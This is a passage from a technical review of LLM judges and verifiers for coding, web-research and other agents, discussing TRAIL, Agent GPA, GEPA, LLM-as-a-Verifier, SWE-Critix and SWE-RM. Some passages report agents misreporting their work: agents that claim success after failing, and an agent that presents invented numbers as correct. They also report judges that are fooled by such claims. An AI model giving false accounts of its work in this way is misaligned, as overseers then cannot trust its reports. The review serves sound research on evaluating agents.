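The last two rows use the same model, so the gain must come from the method. The framework also does as well on SWE-bench as on GAIA, which supports the view that length caused most of the earlier drop.

There are reasons for caution about the size of the gain. Madvil and colleagues define joint accuracy as the share of *predicted* errors that match a label, so a judge that correctly reported one error per trace and missed the rest would score 100%. Deshpande and colleagues give no formula for their joint score, so the older figures may not be on quite the same scale, although the comparison with GPT-5.4 alone avoids this problem.

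Madvil and colleagues also describe their evaluation as zero-shot. This is strictly true only if they set the pass thresholds and wrote the translating model's instructions without using TRAIL's labels. In describing the set-up, they do not explain how they did either.

Finally, a judge can locate an error correctly and still misdiagnose it. In the YouTube example, the judge gave the agent's final step 2 out of 5, a suitably low score for a made-up answer. But the judge's written reason, printed with the full trace, praises the step for complying fully with the requirements and presents the invented numbers as correct.

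The labels are also flawed. In one trace, the agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with an invalid argument. The annotators attached the error to the tool's span in two steps and to the language model's span in the next two, although the cause was the same each time. Some categories also overlap. "Goal Deviation" and "Instruction Non-compliance" both cover an agent that does something other than its task, and in one case the annotators applied both labels to the same behaviour. As with SWE-bench's tests, these flaws limit the score even an excellent judge can reach.

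### Agent GPA's separate judges

Snowflake's system divides the work among its judges by type of mistake, not by span. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that an agent sets a goal, makes a plan and carries out actions, and that errors arise within or between these stages. GPA stands for Goal-Plan-Action. Each judge checks the trace for one type of mistake, gives a score from 0 to 3 and cites the spans where it found problems.

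| Judge | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Plan Quality | Whether the plan suits the goal and the available tools |
| Plan Adherence | Whether the agent did what it had planned |
| Tool Selection | Whether it chose the right tool for each subtask |
| Tool Calling | Whether it gave tools valid inputs and read the outputs correctly |
| Logical Consistency | Whether each step follows from earlier information and instructions |
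| Execution Efficiency | Whether it wasted or repeated steps |

The framework also includes a Goal Fulfillment judge, which assesses whether the agent met the user's goal, but the experiments on TRAIL cover only the six judges in the table. The judges use Claude Sonnet 4, which was not fine-tuned for judging, so any adaptation to a domain is in the prompt.

The prompt has a generic part and a custom part. The generic part sets out criteria that could apply to almost any agent. For Tool Calling, the criteria are whether the inputs were valid and whether the agent acknowledged errors that the tools returned. The custom part describes how the particular agent works, gives one or two examples of human-labelled errors from the development traces, and specifies the format of the answer. For GAIA, it explains how the manager and the search agent take turns, and one of its examples is a plan without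 the closing tag that the agent's instructions required.

Jia and colleagues split the GAIA traces into 58 for development and 59 for testing. With both parts of the prompt, at least one of the six judges caught 267 of the 281 labelled errors in the test traces (95%), and the judges pointed to the right span for 241 (86%). A single judge using TRAIL's own prompt caught 154 (55%) and located 138 (49%), even with a description of the agent added. Human annotators checked these results.

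This result is in-domain because the six judges received labelled examples from other GAIA traces. The single judge received the description but not those examples, so dividing the work among six judges may not explain the whole gain.

These figures measure recall, so they don't count false alarms. On GAIA, 88% of the errors flagged by the Tool Calling judge matched a label, but only 37% of those flagged by the Plan Quality judge did. Jia and colleagues argue that the true precision is higher because the judges sometimes found real errors that TRAIL's annotators had missed.

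They also tried two of the judges on 17 traces from Snowflake Intelligence, the company's data agent, with new custom instructions about checking database queries. On a three-point scale, the Logical Consistency judge agreed with people on 13 traces and the Execution Efficiency judge on 15. The criteria evidently suit other kinds of agent, but because of the custom instructions, this did not test an unadapted judge.

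### Recall on SWE-bench with three kinds of prompt

Writing a custom part for every new agent is slow, so Jia and colleagues tried to automate it with GEPA. GEPA runs a prompt on a set of examples, then has a language model read the results, along with feedback on what went wrong, and propose a rewrite. It keeps the versions that score best and repeats the process. Jia and colleagues started it from the generic part alone.

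GEPA changed the instructions substantially. The generic instructions for Logical Consistency do little more than describe what earns each score. The GEPA version includes a checklist with 12 headings, from checking required formats to tracing how an early mistake affects later steps.

To compare the prompts, the researchers used another language model, called a meta-judge, to check whether each judge's output had caught each labelled error. The table gives recall in percent, averaged over three runs.

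| Test traces and judge | Generic prompt | With hand-written part | After GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, Logical Consistency | 57.9 | 83.6 | 88.8 |
| GAIA, Plan Quality | 33.3 | 52.4 | 76.2 |
| SWE-bench, Logical Consistency | 49.8 | 49.8 (uncertain) | 83.1 |
| SWE-bench, Tool Calling | 70.8 | 55.5 (uncertain) | 84.7 |

The uncertain entries arise because the paper gives two starting points for the gain in Tool Calling, 55.5% and 70.8%. The results section attributes 70.8% to the generic prompt, so 55.5% most likely belongs to the hand-written one. The wording does not confirm this, and it links the 49.8% for Logical Consistency to both prompts.

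If this reading is right, the hand-written instructions lowered recall on Tool Calling by 15 points compared with no instructions. That would make sense if they were the instructions written for GAIA, which describe traces with a manager and a search agent. The SWE-bench traces have neither.

For Execution Efficiency on SWE-bench, Jia and colleagues say only that recall was generally high with every prompt, which they attribute to the coding agent's simple way of working. They give no SWE-bench results for the two planning judges or for Tool Selection. They found that each of the 239 errors they counted in the SWE-bench traces fits the category of at least one of the six judges, but this doesn't measure how many errors the judges can detect.

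The generic prompt gives the clearest measure of zero-shot performance because it contains no examples from SWE-bench and no description of the coding agent. With this prompt, the judge found about half of the Logical Consistency errors and 71% of the Tool Calling errors. Its recall for Logical Consistency was only eight points lower than on GAIA with the same prompt, so the criteria carried over fairly well, but recall was too low in both domains.

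### How far to trust the gains

The SWE-bench test set has only 16 traces. Errors within one trace often share a cause, as with the agent that kept making the same bad call, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. If the 16 traces contained 50 Tool Calling errors, the rise from 70.8% to 84.7% would mean that the judge caught seven more of them. On GAIA, the rise in Plan Quality from 33.3% to 76.2% means that the judge went from catching about five of 14 errors to about 11.

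There are no precision figures on SWE-bench. This matters more for the optimised prompts than for the generic ones, because a judge with a 12-part checklist is likely to report more problems, which raises recall even if many of them are not real. Without precision or a false alarm rate, it is impossible to say how much of the gain from 49.8% to 83.1% reflects better judgement.

The meta-judge is another source of error. On GAIA, with identical prompts, the Tool Calling judge caught 96.9% of the errors according to human reviewers but only 78.6% according to the meta-judge. Jia and colleagues therefore compare prompts only on the meta-judge's figures, which is reasonable as long as the meta-judge is equally strict with all of them. It may be more lenient with the optimised prompts, because their longer and more detailed critiques could be easier for a language model to match to a labelled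 error.

### Which traces GEPA saw

Jia and colleagues conclude that the framework generalises to "entirely unseen domains and agent architectures without any domain-specific manual retuning". Whether SWE-bench was unseen depends on which traces GEPA used to optimise the judges' prompts. GEPA has to score each version of a prompt, most obviously by checking the judge's output against labelled errors. If those errors came from SWE-bench, the judges were optimised using labels from the target domain.

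The paper's appendix on GEPA gives the starting prompts and the optimisation budget, but not the traces. The results section refers to applying GEPA "on the SWE-bench coding traces", which suggests a separate run on labelled examples from that domain.

The optimised prompts printed in the paper suggest the opposite. The Tool Calling prompt includes a warning about agents that assert who composed a piece of music after reading only search snippets. The Logical Consistency prompt instructs the judge to look for the closing tag on plans and mentions the search agent by name. The Plan Quality prompt includes an example of using the search agent to look up a project's history on GitHub. These details all come from web research, so GEPA must have used GAIA traces to produce these prompts. The same Tool Calling prompt appears in another appendix as the starting point for further work on SWE-bench,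 which suggests that the researchers used the GAIA version there.

Only the generic prompt clearly meets the strict zero-shot condition, because the evidence doesn't settle whether GEPA learned only from GAIA or from some of the SWE-bench traces. If it learned only from GAIA, recall of 83% and 85% on SWE-bench would be a strong zero-shot result, subject to the doubts about precision. If it learned from some of the SWE-bench traces, the result shows that a small labelled set can replace hand-written instructions, which would still be useful to a developer but would be adaptation to a known domain.

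The agents are also more alike than "entirely unseen" implies. GAIA's manager and the SWE-bench agent both alternate between writing a thought and writing Python code, under detailed formatting rules. Formatting errors and ignored instructions are so common in TRAIL that a judge that learned to check for them on GAIA could find many on SWE-bench without knowing much about software repair.

Jia and colleagues can fairly claim that their criteria apply to both kinds of agent, that the generic prompt detects a substantial share of errors in coding traces, and that automatic optimisation raised recall there without anyone rewriting the prompts by hand. To support the claim about unseen domains, they need to state which traces GEPA used and report precision. Training did not help the system in *Divergent Paths* on a new benchmark, which is a reason not to assume the more favourable account.

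### Making the scores repeatable with OpenEvolve

An LLM judge can score the same trace differently on different runs. Jia and colleagues ran each judge five times on every trace and measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 when all the runs agree and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance.

When the scores for a judge varied too much, they applied OpenEvolve, an open-source program that improves code by repeated mutation and selection. The code in this case was a file containing the judge's scoring rules and extra guidance. A language model wrote altered versions over 50 rounds, and the program favoured those with the highest fitness. For each trace t, the fitness is:

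fitness_t = 1 / (1 + σ_t) × penalty(|s̄_t − g_t|)

Here σ_t is the standard deviation of the new prompt's scores over five runs, s̄_t is their average, and g_t is a target score. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty factor is 1 if the average is within 0.2 of the target, falls linearly to 0.5 as the distance grows to 0.5, and remains 0.5 at larger distances. A prompt with a standard deviation of 0.085 and an average within 0.2 of the target has a fitness of 0.92. If its average is 0.35 from the target, the factor is 0.75 and the fitness drops to 0.69.

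The paper calls g_t the ground truth, but it is the average score that the starting prompt gave over ten runs. OpenEvolve therefore needs no human labels for the traces, and this step alone would not break the strict zero-shot condition. However, OpenEvolve cannot correct the starting prompt's mistakes, because a new version of the prompt loses fitness if its scores move far from the old ones, even when the old ones were wrong.

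The table shows α on the SWE-bench traces.

| Judge | Before GEPA | After GEPA | After GEPA and OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical Consistency | 0.960 | 0.825 | – |
| Execution Efficiency | 0.618 | 0.804 | – |
| Tool Calling | 0.829 | 0.539 | 0.743 |

GEPA lowered the judge's agreement on Tool Calling from 0.829 to 0.539, and OpenEvolve then raised it to 0.743. Jia and colleagues emphasise this 38% improvement, but the final figure is still below what the judge achieved without either method.

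They also present the high agreement before GEPA as evidence that the framework transfers reliably to new domains. But runs can agree without being accurate. Logical Consistency had the highest agreement, at 0.960, while the generic prompt missed half of the labelled errors.

The improvement from OpenEvolve is also partly an in-sample result. The program scored its candidates on 15 traces sampled from the 31 in SWE-bench, and the researchers then measured agreement on all 31. The final prompt even has a "Repository Analysis" list of faults to look for, which includes "character iteration", the mistake of the agent that printed its file list one letter at a time. A fair test of reliability would use only the 16 traces that OpenEvolve had not sampled, and would report whether the new prompt still finds as many errors as the old one.

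## Verifiers of coding agents with and without training on code

A judge that lists an agent's errors helps developers improve the agent, but often they need only a verifier, which tells them whether an attempt succeeded or which of several attempts to keep. For coding agents, developers can leave a general-purpose model unchanged and improve only the questions they ask it and the way they interpret its scores, or they can train a model on thousands of coding traces with known test results. The first approach uses no labels, so it should be easier to apply to a new domain, while the second should be more accurate on code.

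### Reading a score from probabilities

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, applied one untrained method to coding, robotics and medicine. A model reads a task and two traces, then rates each trace from 1 to 20 on a given criterion. An ordinary judge returns only its most probable score. Kwok and colleagues instead take the probability that the model gives to every possible score and calculate the average:

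R(x, τ) = (1 / CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) φ(v_g)

Here x is the task, τ is the trace and v_g is one of the G score tokens. φ(v_g) is the token's numerical value, and p is its probability. The other two sums run over C criteria and K repeated readings, where K is normally 8. For code, the three criteria are whether the trace meets every requirement of the task, whether the final output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure.

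In the invented example below, the scale has five points and a model rates two traces on one criterion.

| Trace | P(score 3) | P(score 4) | P(score 5) | Most probable score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 | 4.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.8 |

An ordinary judge would call this a tie, but the expected scores favour A. Suppose a second criterion gives A 3.9 and B 3.6. The averages are then R(A) = 4.1 and R(B) = 3.7, or 0.775 and 0.675 after rescaling to run from 0 to 1. The method turns the difference into a probability that A is better:

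P(A is better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.775 − 0.675))) ≈ 0.525

When there are more than two attempts, the one with the highest average probability is chosen. For large pools, a version that needs less computation compares each attempt only with the leaders from a first round.

Kwok and colleagues measured how often the method ranks a successful trace above a failed one on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. A finer scale raised that rate from 73.1% to 77.5%. Combining the three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75% to 76% for each alone.

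Much of the advantage over an ordinary judge comes from avoiding ties. In one task, two agents each had to speed up a database query without changing its output. One waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results. The other gave up waiting, checked its query against an altered copy of the database, and failed the hidden test. A judge with a five-point scale tied the two traces in 88 of 100 runs and preferred the right one in the other 12. The new method, with a 20-point scale, was right 77 times and wrong 23 times. Breaking each tie with a coin toss would have given the ordinary judge about 56 right answers, so the probabilities added information here.

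In another experiment, the probabilities added nothing beyond breaking ties. Kwok and colleagues could not access GPT-5.5's probabilities, so they passed its written reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose probabilities are available. With one reading per pair, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 80.1%. GPT-5.5's own scores had tied on 10.9% of pairs, and each tie counted as an error. Breaking these ties at random would have raised accuracy to about 80.4%.

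### One method on four benchmarks

On three of the four benchmarks, the verifier chose among several attempts at each task. The last column gives its gain over a single attempt as a fraction of the gain a perfect chooser would make. For SWE-bench Verified, this is (78.2 − 76.1) / (84.4 − 76.1), or about a quarter.

| Benchmark | Attempts per task | One attempt (%) | With verifier (%) | Perfect chooser (%) | Headroom captured |
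|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | Five by GPT-5.5 | 83.1 | 86.5 | 92.1 | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified | One each by three models | 76.1 | 78.2 | 84.4 | 25% |
| MedAgentBench (simulated health records) | Five by Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.2 | 73.3 | – | – |

The result on SWE-bench Verified is weaker than it looks because the 76.1% is an average over three models. Claude Opus 4.5 solves 76.8% of the problems, while Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 each solve 75.8%. Always submitting the patch by Opus 4.5 would require no verifier and would solve only seven fewer of the 500 problems, a difference that may well be due to chance.

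An ordinary judge can also provide much of the benefit. On SWE-bench Lite, a weaker agent solved 23.5% of problems with one attempt. Choosing among multiple attempts with an ordinary judge that scored each one separately raised this to 29.7%, and the new method raised it to 33.0%.

The fourth benchmark, RoboRewardBench, contains pairs of videos in which robots follow the same instruction, and the verifier must decide which robot made more progress. On 500 pairs, the method was right 87.4% of the time, while the same model used as an ordinary judge scored 70.8%. RoboReward-8B, which was trained on about 45,000 robot recordings, scored 81.4%. This is the best evidence for using a verifier without task-specific training, although the method evaluated each pair eight times to reach 87.4%. With one evaluation per pair, it scored 81.5%, about the same as RoboReward-8B.

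Kwok and colleagues also applied their formula to RoboReward-8B, which reduced the average error of its ratings from 1.11 to 0.72. A developer can therefore both train a verifier and use the formula to read its scores.

The method's formula stayed the same across domains, but its prompt needs some adaptation to each one. The prompt has blanks for the name of the domain and for "domain specific criteria", which the researchers wrote by hand. This is still strict zero-shot use as long as nobody uses labelled target items to choose the wording. However, Kwok and colleagues studied the scale, the repeats and the code criteria on labelled pairs from Terminal-Bench, so the gain on that benchmark may partly reflect tuning. They spell out the criteria only for code. They also changed the underlying model for robotics, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Qwen 3.6.

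### Tests by other researchers

*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on all of SWE-bench Verified. A single agent made three attempts at each problem, which avoids the difficulty of mixing stronger and weaker models. The agent's own model also served as the verifier.

| Agent and verifier | One attempt (%) | With verifier (%) | Perfect chooser (%) | Headroom captured | Cost compared with one attempt |
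|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 82.2 | 6% | 3.5 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.6 | 74.3 | 80.6 | 21% | 4.2 times |

The gain for MiniMax is smaller than the normal variation between runs. Neither test used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier, so they are not exact replications of the original experiment, but they suggest that a quarter of the headroom is close to the most developers can expect on SWE-bench.

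Overall success rates can hide how often a verifier chooses well. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined five attempts, released by Kwok's team, at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. All five attempts succeeded on 50 tasks and all five failed on three, so the verifier's choice could affect the result on only the other 36. A verifier that chose wrongly on all 36 would still score 56% overall.

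On those 36 tasks, the method picked a successful attempt 24 times when the verifier, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote its scores as text. Kwok's team reported the equivalent of about 28 when reading probabilities from a different model. A verifier by Sun and colleagues that runs its own checks scored 30, but Sun's team gave it credit if any of the attempts tied for first place was successful, which somewhat favours it in this comparison.

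Sun and colleagues also point out that the scores cluster, with 139 of 180 between 0.45 and 0.55. The formula probably causes much of this. Because R runs from 0 to 1, the probability that one trace is better always lies between 0.27 and 0.73, however certain the verifier is. Clustering does no harm when a developer wants the best of several attempts, but it makes setting a cut-off for accepting or rejecting a single attempt harder.

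### How SWE-Critix learned to reject

Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-CRITIX*, instead trained a verifier to accept or reject one trace at a time. They began with 258,000 traces covering 51,000 issues in 1,655 repositories. A single agent, built on the OpenHands framework and Qwen3-Coder-480B, produced all of them, and test results showed which attempts had succeeded. They discarded the roughly 16% of traces that were longer than 64,000 tokens or had no patch.

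They then set aside a random 20% of the issues, with all their traces, as the test set. For supervised training, they took one successful and one failed trace from each remaining issue that had both, for a total of 10,390 traces. A second training set contained all the other failed traces and an equal number of successful ones.

For the supervised stage, GPT-5.5 compared the two traces for each issue and explained why one had succeeded and the other had failed. Hu and Chong rewrote these explanations to suit judging a single trace. They then trained Qwen3-30B, an open model that can reason in writing, to reproduce the explanation and the verdict.

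The second stage was reinforcement learning on the larger set, which has test results but no explanations. The model wrote eight responses to each trace. A response earned +1 if its verdict agreed with the tests and −1 if its verdict disagreed or was not valid. As with MT-RL-Judge, training favoured responses that scored higher than others in their group of eight. A penalty kept the model from moving too far from its supervised version.

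Accuracy on the test set rose from 57% to 66% and then 78%. However, 66% of the test traces were successful, so a verifier that accepted everything would be as accurate as the supervised model. The Youden index J, calculated from the counts that Hu and Chong report, is a better measure of the progress.

| Verifier | Accuracy (%) | Successful traces accepted (%) | Failed traces accepted (%) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
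| Accepting everything | 66.2 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 56.6 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 0.00 |
| After supervised training | 65.6 | 67.3 | 37.6 | 0.30 |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.1 | 85.2 | 35.9 | 0.49 |

The supervised model was no more accurate than a verifier that accepts every trace, although it had learned a good deal about telling successful traces from failed ones. Reinforcement learning mostly restored its acceptance of successful traces. The final model still accepts more than a third of failed traces.

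The results also vary widely among the three collections that supplied the issues.

| Source of issues | Accuracy of accepting everything (%) | Final accuracy (%) | J, untrained | J, supervised | J, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 67.8 | 62.4 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| SWE-rebench | 65.5 | 78.4 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| SWE-smith | 66.1 | 81.5 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

On R2E-Gym, the fully trained model is five points less accurate than a verifier that accepts everything. Its J of 0.19 means that it is slightly better than chance at distinguishing successful traces from failed ones, but it rejects a third of the successful ones. Hu and Chong suggest that it had too little training data from this source. If so, a verifier can do poorly even on a collection included in its training, which is a reason to doubt that it would do well on an unseen one.

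All these results are in-domain. The test issues are new, but the same agent framework and the same model produced the traces for training and testing. Hu and Chong also split the data by issue rather than by repository. The repositories average about 31 issues each, so most test issues must come from projects that are also in the training data. They plan to add traces from other agents, and they have not yet compared SWE-Critix with frontier models or other verifiers.

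### Why untrained verifiers accept failures

Before training, Qwen3-30B correctly rejected 51 of 14,704 failed traces. It gave no usable verdict for about 14% of all traces, according to the counts in the results table (the figure in the text is 9.6%). It accepted 99.8% of the rest.

An untrained model's verdict may not reflect everything the model detects in a trace. In the database example, Gemini 2.5 Flash repeatedly identified that the second agent had checked its query against an altered database. Yet it described the other trace as only "slightly cleaner", and the ordinary judge often gave both traces 5 out of 5. A developer using that score to accept or reject patches would have accepted the failed one. But when Gemini compared two traces and the researchers ranked them by its probabilities, the successful one came out higher more than three quarters of the time.

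Hu and Chong used only the final yes or no from Qwen3-30B. With a J of zero, these verdicts are useless for telling successful traces from failed ones, but J depends on the cut-off. If the untrained model tended to give successful traces a higher probability of "yes", a stricter cut-off would make it useful, and less of the rise in J would be due to training. Measuring the untrained model's AUC would show whether it did.

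Judges of other kinds of agent also miss failures, apparently because they rely on how the agent presents its work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that claim success after failing. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the best judge had an AUC of about 0.65. Judges gave higher failure scores when the agent admitted failure than when it claimed success, whatever the real outcome. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the full task specification did not improve its AUC, which went from 0.640 to 0.632.

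Coding agents commonly finish with a summary of what they have fixed, so the same reliance could explain why Qwen3-30B accepted nearly everything. But the judges also failed on AppWorld, where agents write no such message, so a confident closing message is not the only cause. A dedicated detector reached an AUC of 0.953 there. GPT-4o's AUC rose from 0.394 to 0.537, barely above chance, when it was given a checklist explaining that an agent that only reads data cannot complete a task that requires changing it.

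### What the training mixture changes

SWE-Critix had training traces from only one agent. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RM*, varied the training data to find out which mixtures produce a good verifier. Their verifier also starts from Qwen3-30B, but it writes no explanation. It reads the trace and the patch, and its score is

r = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

This is Kwok and colleagues' formula with one criterion, one reading and two score tokens, worth 1 and 0. The final version was trained on about 100,000 traces from Qwen3-Coder and Claude models.

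Shum and colleagues tested each version on SWE-bench Verified, with 32 attempts per problem. The table gives results for attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, which solves 51.6% of the problems in a single attempt. Calibration error is the average gap between the verifier's scores and the actual success rates, so lower is better. The three groups of rows come from separate experiments.

| Training traces | AUC | Calibration error | Problems solved by the chosen attempt (%) |
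|---|---|---|---|
| By Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 0.785 | 0.148 | 58.6 |
| By Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.778 | 0.113 | 58.2 |
| By both | 0.804 | 0.033 | 59.6 |
| From SWE-rebench | 0.814 | 0.076 | 61.2 |
| From SWE-smith | 0.781 | 0.033 | 58.4 |
| From SWE-Gym | 0.776 | 0.087 | 58.8 |
| From all three | 0.807 | 0.067 | 61.2 |
| Two successes per failure | 0.805 | 0.080 | 62.0 |
| One success per eight failures | 0.778 | 0.349 | 60.2 |

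A verifier trained only on Claude's traces did almost as well as one trained on traces from the agent under test. This suggests that verifiers may transfer between agents, at least when the agents work in similar ways on similar problems. Training on traces from both agents worked somewhat better, which agrees with the finding in *Divergent Paths* that traces from more models help with an unseen model. Adding more collections of issues helped less reliably, since training on SWE-rebench alone gave a slightly higher AUC than training on all three collections.

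The proportion of successes in the training data mainly affected calibration. Shum and colleagues chose two successes per failure, which is not far from the success rates of the agents they tested (52% and 67%). In a domain where agents usually fail, a verifier trained on that mixture might give scores that are too high, and a developer without labels would not notice.

The amount of training data also mattered. With fewer than 5,000 training traces, choosing among more attempts could make the results worse. The verifier picks the attempt it scores highest, so a single failed attempt with a mistakenly high score can spoil the choice, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one.

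When the final SWE-RM chose among the attempts, the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Flash rose by 10.4 points to 62.0%, and that of Qwen3-Coder-Max rose by 7.6 points to 74.6%. It also did better than earlier verifiers on attempts by OpenHands-LM-32B, a model that produced none of SWE-RM's training traces. On those attempts, its AUC was 0.748 and its choices solved 48.8% of problems, compared with 44.6% for the best earlier verifier.

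Some of its advantage comes from being able to read whole traces. In one test, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, it could score only 12.5% of the traces, and its choices solved 67.4% of problems. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, it could score every trace, and its choices solved 74.4%. This problem has not affected SWE-Critix because Hu and Chong removed the longest traces.

A verifier that is good at choosing among attempts may still be poor at accepting or rejecting them one by one. Shum and colleagues trained two early versions of their verifier, each on a different mixture of 20,000 traces. Choosing attempts with either one raised the success rate by about the same amount (4.7 and 4.5 points), but their AUCs were 0.764 and 0.669. When the researchers used the verifiers to reward an agent in training, the agent improved steadily with the first, but training collapsed with the second.

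### A fair contest between the two routes

These results do not show which approach is better. Kwok and colleagues report how well their method chooses among attempts, while Hu and Chong report verdicts on single traces. Shum and colleagues report both, but with agents and numbers of attempts on which the untrained method has not been tested.

Zou and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison, using verifiers that judge an agent's next action rather than its finished trace. They used Qwen3.5-4B as the verifier before and after training it on 30,000 scored actions. When the verifier gave a proposed action a low score, the agent generated alternatives and took the one that scored highest.

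| Agent | No verifier (%) | Untrained verifier (%) | Best trained verifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5 | 76.9 | 77.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.6 | 73.6 | 74.3 |

Training added less than a point in each case, which is within the variation between runs. Its clearer benefit was that the verifier requested alternatives less often, at about 3.5% of steps compared with 8% to 13% without training. DeepSeek's actions were not in the training data, but Zou and colleagues used 202 labelled tasks to help set the score threshold, so the test was not strictly zero-shot.

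*Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) reports a much larger effect from small models trained on two agents' traces to advise coding agents as they work. The advice raised the success rates of six agents on SWE-bench Verified by 5.6 to 16.0 points, and most of the gain came from training. The training tasks differed from the test problems but came from SWE-bench's repositories, so the small models had trained on the same projects even when the agents they advised were new.

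For verifiers of finished traces, the simplest fair test would compare Qwen3-30B, the model behind both SWE-Critix and SWE-RM, before and after training. Both versions would use the same prompt and number of readings, with scores taken from probabilities. Any difference would then be due to training. At present, the untrained method gets many more readings. With three attempts, three criteria and eight repeats, it needs 72 readings of a pair of traces for each problem, while SWE-RM reads each of the three traces once.

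The traces should come from agents and repositories that the trained verifier has not seen, since Li found that error rates can vary between agents. Both verifiers should judge the same attempts. Scale Labs has compared four other kinds of verifier in this way, with 16 patches for each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Researchers should report AUC and J as well as the success rate of the chosen attempts, and give separate results for problems with both successful and failed attempts. They should set any cut-off before looking at labels from the test problems.

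Finally, researchers should test both verifiers on tasks other than code. Kwok and colleagues have tested the untrained method on robots and medical records, but Hu and Chong, like Shum and colleagues, tested their verifiers only on software issues. A trained verifier that kept its advantage on medical records would have learned something general about judging agents. If it fell below the untrained model, as ChartJudge-2B did on molecules, developers would have to weigh its accuracy on code against the cost of training another verifier for each new domain.

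## What a reference answer, a rubric or tests add in a new domain

An evaluator may not know enough about a new domain to tell right answers from wrong ones. Developers can train it on that domain or supply the missing knowledge with each item, as a correct answer, a list of requirements (a rubric) or a set of tests. An evaluator needs this help less if it can judge answers to problems it could not solve itself.

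### Judging questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *No Free Labels*, using 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, and 160 difficult business and finance questions with answers written by experts. Six language models answered all 200 questions. Three analysts with finance degrees then labelled each response correct or incorrect, and the researchers dropped the 13% of responses without a clear verdict.

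Five of the six models also served as judges. Each graded the responses with either no reference answer, its own answer as the reference, or the human-written answer. Because the judges had answered the same questions, Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong.

They measured agreement with the analysts by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

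Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If a judge agrees with people 80% of the time and chance would give 60%, κ is 0.5. The table gives κ for grading single responses.

| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Own answer | Human answer | Answered wrongly: no reference | Own answer | Human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
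| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Without a reference answer, four of the five judges agreed much less with the analysts on questions the judges had themselves answered wrongly. Those questions are probably harder in general, which could explain some of the gap. But giving the judges the human answer raised κ to between 0.55 and 0.72 on the same questions, so they could compare a response with a correct answer well enough.

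The analysts had the same human-written answers when they labelled the responses, which may have inflated the judges' agreement with the analysts. A further test suggests this effect was small. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, κ was 0.69 with the human answers, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers and 0.46 with no reference. The difference between 0.69 and 0.61 was not statistically significant, so developers may be able to use model-written references if people check them.

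Krumdick and colleagues also report that a weak judge with good reference answers can beat a strong judge using its own answers. On single responses, Qwen 2.5 7B with human answers reached 0.63, while GPT-4o with its own answers reached 0.52. But GPT-4o was still ahead at choosing between two responses, by 0.64 to 0.56.

### The harm done by a wrong reference

When Krumdick and colleagues edited the human answers to make them wrong, κ fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 without any reference, because the judges rejected correct responses that disagreed with the faulty answer. When the reference was an answer to an unrelated question, κ was 0.50. The judges occasionally noticed that a reference was wrong and overruled it, but they usually trusted it.

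Unchecked references are often faulty. GPT-4 wrote the references for MT-Bench, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 they examined were incorrect or inconsistent. One reference gives the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3.

A judge that works out its own answer before grading, as RM-R1 does on reasoning questions, runs the same risk. When GPT-4o chose between two responses using its own answer as the reference, κ was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.14 on the rest.

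### Whether checking is easier than solving

The opposing view is that checking is usually easier than solving. Anyone who knows the rules can check a completed sudoku, even one they could not have solved. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 essay by Jason Wei on this asymmetry. Wei's "verifier's law" states that AI systems are easier to train on tasks whose solutions can be verified efficiently and reliably.

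The two views are compatible because tasks differ. Checking a sudoku requires only the rules, but checking a calculation without an answer key often means redoing most of it. Many of the finance questions require such calculations, such as how a two-year lease on telephones affects a company's accounts. Even so, all five judges had a κ above zero without a reference on the questions they had answered wrongly, so they detected some errors in work they could not do themselves.

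These judges are now old, and current models would probably answer many more of the questions. The same difficulty would then arise with harder questions, including those that developers use to test their newest models. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* shows theoretically that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's biases can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half.

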